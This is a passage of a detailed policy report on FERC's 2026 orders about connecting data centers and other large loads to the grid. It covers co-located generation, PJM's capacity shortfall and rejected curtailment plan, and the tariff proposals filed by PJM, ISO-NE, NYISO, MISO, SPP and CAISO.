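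The limit depends on the data center's forecast use, not its actual use. If the data center uses 150 MW, up to 30 MW of the plant's output goes to other customers. If it uses 200 MW, at least 20 MW must come from elsewhere. Small forecasting errors should do little harm, but an owner that controlled both sites could profit by overestimating the data center's use when prices were high.

Someone must buy transmission service to deliver the 180 MW across public lines, because the right to inject power doesn't include the right to deliver it. At first, that may be only short-term or non-firm service, if the lines have room. To obtain network service, the plant must first get an ordinary connection through the slower process.

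Commissioner Rosner called the output limit the "secret sauce" of SPP's proposal, arguing that it protects other customers from rising bills because the plant and the load offset each other. His argument is most convincing for transmission line costs. A new plant that may serve only one customer adds nothing to the region's supply in normal conditions, though it does spare other plants from serving the data center.

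### What FERC suggested for PJM

FERC described three approaches PJM could take and invited others, and did not expect PJM to copy SPP. One approach resembles HILLGA and would limit a plant's output to the load's hourly forecast. For a plant serving a nearby load, FERC thought this service should be temporary, lasting until the plant qualifies for an ordinary connection.

Another would let a new plant and a new data center share an existing plant's connection, as long as the site never sends out more power than the existing agreement allows. Constellation had proposed something similar, arguing that PJM has already studied those connections and built the upgrades they need. Constellation would benefit because it owns existing plants whose connections would become more valuable.

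The last approach is for a new plant and a new data center that share a new connection but send no power to the grid. Either kind of shared connection could be temporary or permanent.

The table applies the three approaches to the same 300 MW plant when the data center needs 180 MW, assuming the forecast is right. In the shared-connection cases, the existing plant may send out up to 500 MW.

| Approach | Most the new plant can generate | What the site or plant sends to the grid |
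|---|---|---|
| Output limited to a nearby load's forecast | 180 MW | 180 MW, for use nearby |
| Shared connection, existing plant running at 500 MW | 180 MW | 500 MW, as before |
| Shared connection, existing plant running at 380 MW | 300 MW | 500 MW |
| New shared connection with no injection | 180 MW | Nothing |

Sharing an existing connection makes the best use of the new plant, because the new plant can fill any capacity the old one leaves unused. This would be most useful beside a solar farm or a rarely used gas plant. A nuclear plant that runs at full output almost all the time leaves little capacity to share.

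FERC also asked PJM whether these new plants could sell into its markets and count toward the region's generating capacity. If PJM bought capacity to cover the data center's full demand but did not count the plant built to serve it, the data center could pay for generation twice.

### Objections to pairing plants with data centers

Critics worry that data centers will take over existing plants that now supply everyone. If a 1,000 MW nuclear plant starts supplying a 500 MW data center on its site, other customers lose half its output, and replacing it may require new lines as well as new plants. But a data center that bought 500 MW from the grid would leave the region equally short of power, so co-location mainly changes where the power flows and who pays for the lines.

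Under FERC's approach, the plant's owner pays for any upgrades to the lines. Exelon and FirstEnergy called this a "new paradigm" and warned that developers would look for sites with low upgrade costs. FERC replied that PJM's tariff already makes owners pay for upgrades needed because of changes to their plants, including a reduction in capacity. This protects other customers from the cost of the upgrades but doesn't replace the lost generation. States can address that problem by deciding which plants may serve co-located loads. The problem mostly doesn't arise under HILLGA, because an owner can't use that process to shift existing output to a data center.

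Exelon and FirstEnergy also argued that co-located loads rely on the grid more than their meters show. Their best example was nuclear plants, whose licenses require a grid connection. According to the companies, these plants can't follow changes in demand or restart the system after a blackout, so a data center beside one always depends on other plants, even if its net draw from the grid is zero. The data center can also get backup power through the connection, and the owner can sell power the site doesn't need.

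FERC accepted that these benefits are real, which is why co-located loads must pay for regulation and black start service based on their full demand. But it did not accept that they should pay for network service as if all their power came from distant plants, since at least part of it comes from the plant next door. The two companies countered that services such as black start are useless without the transmission lines that deliver them. That is a fair point, and it means the dispute is about how much a rarely used connection is worth.

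Queue-jumping is a more direct concern in SPP. A gas plant for a data center could get its connection agreement in five months, while a wind farm developer may already have waited years. SPP took steps to protect projects already in line. HILLGA applications do not get priority over them, and SPP leaves the new plants out of the models for those projects until its regular planning models include them. Outside consultants, paid from the applicants' deposits, do most of the extra work. FERC agreed that these measures should prevent HILLGA from delaying the other projects or raising their upgrade costs. The Solar Energy Industries Association insisted that SPP keep its promise to give the ordinary queue enough resources.

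The protection is weaker for developers who apply later. Once SPP's planning models include a HILLGA plant, later studies will treat it as part of the existing grid, and the plant may already have used the cheapest capacity on nearby lines.

The plant's agreement ends automatically five years after it starts operating. To stay connected, the owner must go through the ordinary study process and accept its costs. By then the data center may depend on the plant, so a prudent owner would apply well before the five years are up.

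## Must a data center bring its own generation or cut its use at peak?

No, the June orders don't require a data center to build a power plant or to reduce its demand when electricity is scarce. FERC asked the grid operators to consider faster service for large loads that do either voluntarily, and required each operator to report on how its region would secure enough generation. PJM later proposed a rule under which new data centers would have had to bring new generating capacity or accept that PJM could cut their use before cutting existing customers' use. FERC rejected that plan on October 9, 2026.

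A state law or a contract with the utility can still require a data center to bring its own generation or cut its use at peak. FERC also suggested in June that PJM be able to disconnect large loads remotely in emergencies, but this would not require a data center to use less power at every summer peak.

### Where the belief comes from

One principle in the Energy Secretary's October 2025 proposal offered an expedited 60-day study to large loads that agreed to be curtailable or to run their own generation at or near the site, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. A developer that declined could still have asked to connect. FERC has not adopted the proposal.

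FERC can't enforce the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which data center developers promised to secure their own power. The American Public Power Association notes that the pledge's sponsors expanded it in July 2026, soon after the June orders.

FERC's June order described two plans that PJM had under discussion, which probably adds to the confusion. One was a "voluntary" path for large loads that bring their own new generation, and the other was a "connect-and-manage" framework for those that don't. FERC did not order PJM to adopt either one.

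### Why faster connections can't supply the power

Transmission lines deliver electricity but don't produce it. If every available plant is running on the hottest afternoon of the year and demand still exceeds supply, another data center makes the shortage worse, however well it is connected to the grid. Faster studies could also worsen the shortage, because data centers would arrive sooner while power plants would take as long to build as before.

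In the PJM order, FERC wrote that large loads appear to be connecting faster than the region is adding generation, which raises costs and reliability risks. It feared that PJM's efforts to add supply "may fall short" as older plants retire. But FERC has less power over generation than over transmission, because states select, site and permit power plants, as FERC acknowledged in its fact sheet on the orders. That is probably why it asked for a report on generation instead of including the subject in its findings against the tariff.

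Power plants can also be delayed after they secure a grid connection agreement. Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* reports that projects totaling 51 GW had signed connection agreements with PJM by August 2026. Problems outside PJM's control, such as state permitting and supply chain backlogs, had stalled or slowed many of them. Another 715 projects, totaling 201.5 GW, had qualified for the first round of PJM's reformed study process. Gas plants made up almost half of that capacity.

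### What PJM's shortfall means

PJM buys generating capacity in an auction for each delivery year, which runs from June through May. Power plant owners commit to being available, as do some customers that can cut their demand. Utilities and retail suppliers pay for those commitments.

Before the auction, PJM calculates its reliability requirement, the amount of capacity it needs to keep supply shortages from causing outages more than about one day in ten years. It measures this in unforced capacity, which counts only what PJM expects each resource to contribute when supplies are tight, so a 100 MW solar farm counts for much less than 100 MW.

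The widely reported 6.6 GW shortfall is from PJM's auction for 2027/2028, which ended 6,623 MW below the requirement. The latest auction, held from June 30 to July 7, 2026, ended 6,831.3 MW short for 2028/2029, according to Power Magazine. The figures cover different years, so they can't be added together. PJM's board wrote in July that the shortfall "is increasing" (PJM, 2026), but it grew only about 3 percent between the two auctions.

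The latest auction reached its price cap of $325 per MW-day, so the price could not rise further to attract more supply. The shortfall equals about 4 percent of PJM's record summer peak.

The 6.8 GW figure means that PJM would start the year with a thinner margin than its standard calls for, which makes outages more likely in extreme heat or cold. It is not a forecast that PJM will black out 6.8 GW of customers, and a mild year might pass without outages.

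The shortfall also depends on the demand forecast. The Jefferies analysts say lower forecasts could remove most of the need for PJM's special purchase of capacity. If they are right, much of the shortfall came from data centers that will open later than utilities had forecast or never open.

### The 30-day reports

FERC described the reports as explaining how each operator "intends to ensure" adequate generation, but its detailed instructions to PJM asked for less. FERC wanted:

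- the status of proposals that PJM was discussing with its members on generation for new large loads
- a schedule of votes and other milestones, with the date PJM expected to file each proposal
- a list of other efforts to add generating capacity faster, also with dates

FERC "strongly" encouraged new proposals, but it did not ask PJM to commit to a specific number of megawatts. PJM could therefore comply without showing that it would have enough power.

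PJM filed its 11-page report, PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), on July 20. It covered a fast track for new power plants, a special purchase of capacity, and rules for large loads that don't bring enough supply. FERC had already accepted the fast track in June, and it has since ruled on the other two:

| PJM proposal | Filed in 2026 | FERC's decision |
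|---|---|---|
| Fast track for new power plants | February 27 | Accepted June 9 |
| Backstop purchase of new capacity | July 31 | Accepted September 29, but suspended for five months |
| Large load definition and registry | August 13 | Accepted October 9 |
| Curtailment of large loads without new capacity | August 13 | Rejected October 9 |

The fast track lets PJM consider up to ten requests a year for large new plants or for increases in output at existing ones. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) approved it as a separate process from the ordinary queue. PJM had already won approval for new plants to take over the connection rights of retiring ones and for owners to use spare capacity in existing connections. These changes can save a developer time in the queue, but not in obtaining permits or building the plant.

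PJM also reported on a longer-term review of its capacity market, which it expects to lead to a filing in 2027. One option is to require long-term contracts to cover most demand. Another is to let areas within PJM choose different reliability standards, with areas that buy less capacity knowingly accepting a greater risk of cuts. A third is to have power plants earn more from selling energy and less from capacity payments.

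### How PJM arrived at compulsory curtailment

PJM's independent market monitor had wanted a stricter rule. It proposed a queue that would keep large loads from coming online until enough generation and transmission were in place, and it filed a complaint on the issue with FERC in November 2025. PJM responded that the monitor was trying to limit PJM's choices while PJM was still consulting its members, according to RTO Insider. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026.

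PJM's board had meanwhile taken a different approach, deciding on January 16, 2026, that large loads would have to bring their own capacity or be subject to curtailment at PJM's request. The board also ordered the fast track for power plants, changes to demand forecasting and work on a backstop purchase. PJM called the curtailment part "connect and manage," because it would let data centers connect before the region had enough generation and then manage the shortage by reducing their use.

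At about the same time, the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of the PJM states endorsed a set of principles for the region. Four days after the board's decision, PJM told FERC that it would consider those principles when designing the backstop purchase (PJM, 2026).

PJM held an accelerated consultation on both ideas from April to June. Its members, staff and market monitor submitted 24 proposals, 11 of them on how to serve large loads during a shortage. The members' votes were advisory, and the board made the final choice on July 27. By then PJM had renamed the curtailment plan Interim Resource Adequacy Service (IRAS).

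### How the plan would have worked

IRAS would have applied to new large loads entering service after June 1, 2027. Power Magazine describes where PJM planned to put it in the sequence of steps it takes when supplies run short:

1. PJM runs the available power plants and calls on customers that reduce their demand in response to prices.
2. It cuts non-firm power exchanges with other regions and, where possible, certain non-firm transmission service.
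3. It reduces new large loads that lack enough new capacity. This was the step IRAS would have added.
4. It calls on existing customers in its pre-emergency program.
5. It moves on to its other emergency procedures.

Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that PJM would cut power only when grid conditions required it, not just because some load was uncovered. According to PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), the plan was meant to protect residential and other existing customers from outages in extreme conditions while data centers continued to connect.

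Suppose a 300 MW data center opened in 2028 with contracts for 200 MW of qualifying new capacity. Ignoring the reserve margin, it would have 100 MW of uncovered load. In a shortage, PJM could tell it to draw 100 MW less from the grid. The data center might do this by running generators or doing less computing. With no new capacity, all 300 MW would be subject to cuts.

PJM also required the capacity to be "new and not repackaged," so a contract for an old nuclear plant's existing output would not have qualified. The owner generally had to offer the capacity in PJM's auctions for ten consecutive years and accept whatever price resulted. A data center could combine several sources, and one plant could serve several data centers, provided nobody counted the same megawatt twice. Because PJM counts unforced capacity, a plant credited with 80 percent of its rated output would have to be rated at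 250 MW to cover 200 MW of demand.

Data centers that reduced their use would have been eligible for payment, at up to half the rate PJM charges power plants that fail to perform in an emergency, though they could have waived the money. States would have decided which retail customers funded the payments, so households could have ended up paying data centers for cuts that the plan's supporters considered the data centers' own responsibility.

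The plan would also have changed the capacity auctions, starting with the one for 2029/2030. PJM would have excluded uncovered growth in large loads from the demand it buys capacity for, whether or not it ever had to cut those loads. PJM wanted to keep new data centers from raising the capacity price everyone else pays. If PJM buys 150,000 MW, each extra $10 per MW per day costs customers about $550 million a year.

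The drawback of excluding the data centers is that the auction would no longer signal a need for new plants to serve them, so someone else would have to arrange that supply.

### The backstop purchase

PJM also planned to address the shortfall through a one-time purchase of new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. It planned to sign contracts of up to 15 years with new power plants, batteries and customers able to reduce demand. The initial target was 6,831.3 MW, the full shortfall from the latest auction, minus any new capacity that large loads had already arranged. PJM would have accepted an average cost of up to $555 per MW a day, about 70 percent above the auction's price cap. At that cost, buying the full 6,831.3 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

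PJM would have charged the remaining costs to utilities and retail suppliers, and each state would have decided how much its data centers paid. PJM hoped to start buying on September 30 and finish before its next capacity auction in December.

FERC's September 29 order ended that schedule. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* explains that FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months. FERC also ordered written arguments on PJM's division of the costs, the collateral utilities and suppliers would post, and the provisions on transmission owners' exit. It encouraged PJM to file a better proposal without waiting for the arguments to finish. By early November, PJM had revised the plan to reduce the risks to utilities.

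### FERC's October ruling

Ten days after suspending the backstop purchase, FERC rejected the curtailment plan and the rules for new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC found that either the proposals appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or PJM had not shown them to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) attributes the rejection mostly to state authority.

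Section 205 requires a company to justify its own proposal, so FERC could reject PJM's plan without finding that it was definitely discriminatory. Howland reports that FERC said only that the plan "may be" discriminatory. PJM could try to answer that objection with better evidence or a different design. More evidence would not resolve the objection about jurisdiction, because it cannot give FERC authority that belongs to the states.

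The jurisdictional problem probably arises because PJM wanted to decide whose power would be cut first. States regulate the terms of a data center's retail service, including whether a utility may interrupt one class of customers before another. At a July conference on PJM's governance, the commissioners had already listed curtailment priorities for large loads among the subjects on which state action was critical. PJM left the states some decisions, such as how to fund the payments, but a federal tariff would still have determined which retail customers were cut first, even in a state that preferred a different order.

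The requirement to bring new capacity raises a similar question, because states also decide which generating resources their utilities should rely on.

FERC itself has ordered PJM to offer services that PJM can cut early, including when generation runs short. These services likely differ from IRAS in that a utility chooses them for a customer willing to limit its use. Under IRAS, PJM could have cut a new data center even if its utility had paid for firm transmission service.

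PJM kept the registry and the definition of a large load. The definition covers demand of at least 50 MW at one electrical site and, in some configurations, counts affiliated facilities within a mile of each other together. Three affiliated 20 MW buildings on neighboring lots could therefore count as a single large load.

The registry will record where each large load is, when it is due to open, how much power it will use and what backup generation or new capacity it has. State regulators will have access, subject to confidentiality rules, and PJM plans to publish totals. The registry could help PJM track the progress of each project, as the Department of Energy asked in an October filing at FERC. A state that wants data centers to cut their use first in a shortage could also use it to identify them.

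PJM's next major proposal on large loads, in November, was about studying new loads and power plants together. Without IRAS, a data center that opens after June 2027 will have the same place in PJM's emergency sequence as other customers, unless it has agreed to earlier cuts or its state or utility requires them.

The rejection also meant that uncovered data centers still counted toward demand in the December auction, which state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone.

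### Should new customers lose power first?

PJM defended the plan by arguing that large loads without enough supply should not make service less reliable for everyone else. Existing power plants roughly met existing customers' demand, and data centers account for nearly all the growth PJM forecast through 2030. A developer who knows PJM may cut its power also has a reason to pay for a new plant. If everyone shares the shortage equally, a developer can leave that expense to others. The plan was also more generous to data centers than the market monitor's queue, because they could open without waiting for new generation.

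The objection is that a customer's opening date has little to do with how much it contributes to a shortage. Two identical 60 MW data centers on the same street, one opened in May 2027 and the other in July, would put the same strain on the grid on a hot afternoon in 2028, but PJM could cut only the newer one under IRAS. A new housing development that added 60 MW of air conditioning would also have been exempt. The Federal Power Act allows different treatment of customers whose circumstances differ, so PJM needed to show that a new data center's circumstances differ in a way that matters.

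By May 2027, PJM already knew that it was short of capacity for the year beginning that June. So its best answer, that the older data center connected when the region still had capacity to spare, wouldn't quite be true of one that opened that May. Power plant retirements also contributed to the shortage. About 15 GW of generation has retired in PJM since 2022, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026), more than twice the shortfall in the latest auction. A rule that assigns the whole risk to new customers doesn't account for those retirements.

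The ruling leaves mandatory curtailment largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). That respects the legal boundary but creates a practical problem, because PJM's states share one pool of generation. If Ohio makes its data centers reduce their use first, customers in Virginia benefit too, while Ohio may lose investment to Virginia. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act.

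### What other operators can still do

FERC ruled only on PJM's proposal, so other operators can still propose different designs. The objection about state authority is most likely to affect them, because the same federal law applies in all six regions. The concern about discrimination depends more on each plan's details and supporting evidence.

The safest course is probably to reward data centers that bring capacity instead of penalizing those that don't. SPP's approved fast process for power plants that serve nearby large loads works this way, because a data center can decline to use it and still connect to the grid through the ordinary process. Howland reports that some operators included bring-your-own-capacity rules in their November filings, a month after the PJM ruling.

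An operator could also place the duty on utilities. SPP already requires its transmission customers to have enough generation for the loads they serve, so a utility that adds a data center has to find more supply. Such a rule does not single out new data centers, and it leaves states to oversee how the utility meets it. The rule would be harder to copy in PJM because PJM relies on a central auction to secure capacity and many customers there can switch suppliers. A supplier may hesitate to sign a 15-year contract for a new plant if the data center it serves could leave in three years.

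## What have the six grid operators proposed in response?

All six grid operators responded with tariff proposals under Section 205 instead of defending their existing rules. PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a review lasting about a year. ISO-NE, NYISO, MISO and SPP would automatically cut power to non-firm large loads when the market price rises above a set level. CAISO, which doesn't sell transmission reservations, also filed a proposal. The existing tariffs stay in force until FERC accepts the changes.

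### Who filed, and when

ISO-NE filed on November 13, and PJM, MISO, CAISO and NYISO followed on November 16. According to Gayed, SPP filed last, in three dockets on November 18 and 19, because FERC had given it until November 20. This is probably why Patel's November 19 count of five operators left out SPP.

Gayed writes for investors, recommends a stock in the same article, and takes many of the tariff terms from an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. PJM and ISO-NE give the same filing dates for their proposals as he does, and PJM gives the same length for its review. His account is secondhand for the terms of the MISO, SPP and NYISO filings in November, so a developer should check those figures against the dockets.

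### PJM: one review for data centers and power plants

PJM started with the largest forecast growth of the six operators and no study process designed for large loads. It calls its proposal Fast Energization (docket ER27-531). The filing is 1,067 pages long, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Isabel Miller, 2026).

PJM now studies power plants and service for large loads in separate processes. It proposes to study them together, along with the transmission upgrades they need. PJM (2026) expects this to cut the time from two years to one. The process would begin with quick rounds of screening to show developers what their projects are likely to face. Developers would then decide whether to meet the readiness and financial requirements, which PJM would make stricter and apply sooner.

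One year is four to six times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested, but FERC had in mind a study of one request for one large load, and PJM would be studying many loads and plants at once. A joint review could avoid some repeated work, because planners would not have to ignore nearby data centers or power plants. The early screening might give a developer much of what a 90-day study would, if PJM finishes it quickly and the results include upgrade costs.

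The two-year baseline may not apply to every data center, because a utility that already takes network service can currently add one without joining PJM's queue. If Fast Energization requires the yearlong review for these additions, some data centers could wait longer than they do now.

The length of the study also matters more for flexible customers. In the earlier example of a four-year upgrade, extending the study from three months to twelve lengthens the total wait from 51 months to 60. But a data center that can use interim service during construction doesn't have to wait those four years, so the study may be most of its delay, and nine more months would be a large increase.

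PJM accepted almost all of FERC's suggestion on flexible service. Gayed reports that PJM would open interim network service and both kinds of contract demand service to any qualifying large load, even one not located at a power plant. Customers would have to reduce their electricity use within five minutes of an order from PJM.

Under the five-minute rule, a 300 MW data center that had to stop drawing power altogether would reduce its demand by 60 MW per minute, three times SPP's normal limit. PJM plans to write its own limits later on how fast demand may change, and will have to make them compatible with the five-minute rule.

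The penalties may also cause a dispute. According to Gayed, PJM would suspend a customer's service for 120 days after one missed order and terminate it after a second. For loads at power plants, FERC allowed that suspension only for malfunctioning equipment and refused to let PJM disqualify customers after a single missed order. Suspending service after a first missed order would be a milder version of the penalty FERC rejected.

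PJM addressed costs mainly by promising to show states which transmission costs come from data centers, so that the states could charge data centers for them. It left the guarantee of a minimum payment to the transmission owners, who also planned to file any proposal to fine customers that exceed their limits, according to FERC's August letter.

PJM had also told FERC that its proposal would consider alternative transmission technologies, such as dynamic line ratings. In its November summary, PJM mentions "next-generation technologies" only as a goal of its five-year strategy. FERC faulted PJM's tariff on this point in June, so this is one of the first things to check in the full filing.

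#### A separate filing on staying connected

PJM filed its rules for riding through grid disturbances separately on the same day (docket ER27-522), so FERC can approve them even if it rejects the joint study. The rules would cover data centers and other computing sites of 50 MW or more and take effect on January 16, 2027.

The proposed requirements would also apply to existing sites. PJM already serves about 10 GW of such load, according to PJM Inside Lines. Existing data centers would have to comply within a year of the effective date or of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. New ones would have to show that they comply before connecting.

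Unlike SPP's rules, PJM's would apply to the data centers that disconnected from the grid in July 2026. PJM says its standards would have reduced the effects of that event if the sites had met them. The main objection is likely to be the cost of changing existing equipment. Utilities may also have to amend retail contracts that don't cover voltage dips.

### ISO-NE: rules for data centers that mostly haven't come

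New England has few large loads to connect. In May, ISO-NE (2026) reported that transmission owners knew of only two proposed projects in formal study, totaling at most 285 MW. Neither was likely to affect the region's demand before the winter of 2027/2028. ISO-NE's forecast includes only about 110 MW of large loads at peak in the 2030s because it accounts for how likely each project is to go ahead.

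ISO-NE proposed changes in all five of FERC's categories (docket ER27-484). It filed jointly with its transmission owners and the New England Power Pool (NEPOOL), the association of companies that take part in the region's electricity markets. Their support should reduce protests from within the region.

ISO New England's proposal defines a large load as a commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected above 60 kilovolts, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). FERC had suggested a threshold of 69 kilovolts. A 60 MW data center on a 69-kilovolt line would therefore count as a large load in New England but not under FERC's definition.

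An applicant would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit. The new process would start on June 1, 2027, which would give the region more than six months to prepare.

#### How a price can cut off a data center

ISO-NE would cut some or all of the power it delivers to a non-firm large load when the market price exceeds $250 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Grid operators recalculate wholesale prices every few minutes for each part of the network. Prices rise when the operator has to run expensive plants or when a congested line keeps cheaper power from reaching an area.

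Suppose a non-firm data center is using 200 MW and the price is about to pass $250. If the operator can hold the price at $250 by cutting 60 MW, the data center keeps the other 140 MW. If the shortage gets worse, the data center could lose the rest.

This design lets developers estimate how often they would be cut. Clean-energy trade groups complained that customers couldn't tell this in PJM. Past prices are public, so a developer in New England can count the hours in which the price near its site exceeded $250. That count would probably underestimate future cuts, because new data centers raise prices. High prices in New England also tend to come during cold spells when natural gas is scarce. These spells can last for days, much longer than a battery built for a four-hour cut could run.

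The price trigger gives customers with firm service priority over the data center, regardless of what the power is worth to the data center. In the earlier example, leaving one megawatt of AI chips idle costs their owner about $570 an hour. At a price of $300, the owner would rather keep buying, but ISO-NE would cut the load anyway and leave the power for customers with firm service.

#### Firm service and new capacity

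Sean (2026), in *ISO-NE Large Loads*, on a markets website, writes that a data center can either bring new generating capacity to get firm power or cut its power use when the price exceeds $250. ISO-NE expects to file the detailed rules on new capacity in 2027. Those rules will also determine how large loads count when the region calculates how much capacity it needs.

A New England data center without new capacity would lose power before other customers. This part of the proposal carries the most legal risk. In October, FERC rejected PJM's similar plan to cut power to new large loads that lacked matching capacity, partly because it intruded on state authority.

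ISO-NE's best defense is probably that it would be selling two kinds of transmission service, which FERC regulates, and letting customers choose between them. That argument is weaker if a data center can't get firm service without paying for a new power plant, because the states could then say that ISO-NE is deciding which generation their utilities must buy. FERC may not have to settle the question until it sees the 2027 rules, and a delay would affect few developers because there are few projects.

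### NYISO: connection rules first, generation later

NYISO began revising its process for connecting large loads before FERC issued the June orders. Its original schedule, described in Harris Beach Murtha's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*, started with discussions in February 2026. NYISO would then have sought committee approval in November, followed by board approval and a filing at FERC in December.

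NYISO filed its proposal on November 16 (docket ER27-517), about a month early. The show cause order thus sped up work that was already under way. Under the proposal, NYISO would cut non-firm large loads at a price of $200 per MWh, according to Gayed.

NYISO plans a second Section 205 filing around March 2027, with changes to its planning and markets. The plan appears in its July report on generation, which NEPOOL's lawyers summarized in a memo. A developer in New York may therefore learn how NYISO would study a data center several months before learning how the state's electricity market will treat the data center's demand. But separate filings have an advantage, because FERC could reject the market changes and leave the connection rules in place.

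### MISO: a larger area for pairing plants with data centers

In its order to MISO, FERC cited rapid growth in data centers. In July, MISO was preparing an agreement for power plants that send no power to the grid and a joint study of new loads and generation, which it expected to file around the end of September. It filed a broader proposal on November 16 (docket ER27-526).

The agreement resembles the no-injection connection that FERC suggested to PJM, and would suit a plant that serves only a data center on its own site.

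The joint study would take 120 days, a month longer than the top of FERC's suggested range, but it would also cover the power plants. Data centers of 200 MW or less could not use it.

MISO's process requires only that the load and the new generation be in the same zone, usually a single state, as Howland reported in October. Under SPP's comparable process, they can be at most two substations apart. MISO's larger area gives developers many more sites to choose from, but power crossing a whole state may have to travel over lines that are already congested, so the process is less likely to avoid transmission upgrades. Its main benefit is matching new demand with new supply in the same zone.

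According to Gayed, the November proposal includes:

- a non-refundable application fee of $250,000
- an obligation on customers to pay for upgrades even if they never build the data center
- non-firm service that MISO would cut at a price of $100 per MWh

The fee is 25 times the non-refundable part of SPP's charge for its large-load study. A developer that applied for the same project in three places within MISO would lose $750,000. That may deter a small speculator, but it won't deter a large technology company planning a 300 MW data center, whose computing equipment would cost $7.5 billion at the price assumed earlier.

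The obligation to pay for upgrades is more important. MISO would apparently have customers fund the upgrades themselves, instead of making the minimum payment FERC suggested. That is closer to what the Energy Secretary and several state consumer advocates wanted, though how close depends on whether customers would get any of the money back, for instance through credits against their transmission charges.

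### SPP: what was left after its earlier reforms

SPP had less to fix than the others, because FERC had already approved its 90-day study, its fast process for nearby power plants and its seven-year non-firm service.

SPP's November package (dockets ER27-559, ER27-577 and ER27-578) dealt at least partly with costs and flexible demand. In July, SPP said it was developing a service called Price Adaptive Load and would file it by November 16. The package probably includes this service, since Gayed reports that SPP would cut non-firm large loads at $25 per MWh.

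That figure is far below the triggers in other regions. Wholesale power on the Great Plains has often sold for around $25 in recent years. If SPP cut customers off whenever the price rose above its figure, they could lose power in a large share of hours. A cryptocurrency mine might accept such terms in return for a quick connection, but few AI data centers would. SPP's figure may also work differently from the others, in which case comparing the four prices is misleading.

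SPP also proposed to limit how much of the cost of a large load's upgrades the whole region shares. Gayed gives the limit as $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less. The two amounts are equal at 50 MW. For anything larger, the $25 million limit applies, so the shared amount per megawatt falls as the project grows:

- A 50 MW data center could have up to $500,000 of upgrades per MW paid for by the region.
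- For a 300 MW data center, the figure would be about $83,000 per MW.
- For a 1,000 MW campus, it would be $25,000 per MW.

The consumer advocates in the PJM case used an example of a 200 MW data center that needs $232 million of upgrades. If SPP's limit applies to each large load, the region would share $25 million of that cost and leave $207 million, or 89 percent, to others. This would protect distant customers much better than a minimum payment based on megawatts. Nearby customers would also be protected if the data center's utility pays the $207 million directly, but their bills could rise if the local transmission zone pays it.

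### CAISO: no reservations to speed up

FERC (2026) suggested the same 50 MW definition to CAISO as to PJM. In California, however, companies schedule the power they need through CAISO's market instead of reserving transmission, and the utilities that own the lines study and connect new customers.

Several of FERC's suggestions therefore don't fit CAISO easily. Nobody submits service requests to CAISO, so it has no study of them to shorten. Firm and non-firm contract demand also have no direct equivalent there, since both reserve a fixed number of megawatts. CAISO arguably had the best case of the six for defending its existing tariff.

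CAISO also had less reason to worry about having enough generation. California has added nearly 36,000 MW of capacity since 2020 and has over 2,500 MW more than its reliability standard requires, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026). The state's energy commission expects data center demand on CAISO's grid to grow by 1,800 MW by 2030 and 4,900 MW by 2040. PJM's forecast for growth by 2030 is more than 16 times as large.

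CAISO had started work on technical requirements for large loads before the June orders and published a draft on June 15. It then widened the project to respond to FERC. CAISO's *Large loads Straw Proposal* (2026), published in August, says the project includes planning, transmission services, cost responsibility and operating rules. CAISO filed its tariff proposal on November 16 (docket ER27-532). Gayed lists curtailment prices for four operators, but not for CAISO.

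### The proposals side by side

The table separates the operators' proposals from rules already in force. Where an entry is "Not found," the operator's full filing may still cover the subject.

| Operator | Size threshold | Study time | Flexible service | Paired generation | Cost protection | Proposed effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 50 MW for ride-through rules; not found for the joint study | About one year | Three services, with cuts within five minutes | Studied together with loads | Cost data for states; owners planned a minimum-payment agreement | January 16, 2027 for ride-through rules; not found for the rest |
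| MISO | Above 200 MW for the joint study; not found for other rules | 120 days for the joint study | Non-firm, cut at $100 per MWh | Joint study within one zone; zero-injection agreement planned | Customers pay for upgrades even if they don't build | Not found |
| SPP | Not found; 50 MW, or 10 MW at 69 kilovolts or below, already in force | Not found; 90 days already in force | Non-firm, cut at $25 per MWh | Not found; fast process already in force | Limit on upgrade costs shared by the region | Not found |
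| NYISO | Not found | Not found | Non-firm, cut at $200 per MWh | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| ISO-NE | 50 MW, connected above 60 kilovolts | Not found | Non-firm, cut above $250 per MWh | Not found | Not found | June 1, 2027 for applications and studies |
| CAISO | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

### Comments, protests and FERC's next decisions

FERC normally gives outsiders 21 days to comment on a Section 205 filing. On that schedule, comments on ISO-NE's proposal were due on December 4, and comments on the other operators' proposals are due between December 7 and December 10. As of early December, it is too soon to judge the opposition.

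PJM asked for a longer period, with 60 days for comments, ending on January 15, 2027, and an order from FERC within 120 days, by March 16. PJM said it might improve the proposal during that time as it kept talking with its members and others. The request also suggests that PJM expects a difficult case.

In *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026), John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association calls PJM's plan a "mega queue" and argues that it would slow the connection of both new power plants and new customers. His article is an opinion piece, not a protest filed with FERC. The association supported PJM's request for more time in August, so PJM has lost at least one supporter.

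Miller's criticism suggests the main risk in a joint review: if one large project drops out, planners may have to revise the results for the loads and plants that depended on it. PJM intends its stricter entry requirements to prevent this by removing weak projects early. Whether they would work depends on how many developers withdraw after the screening, when withdrawing is more expensive for everyone else.

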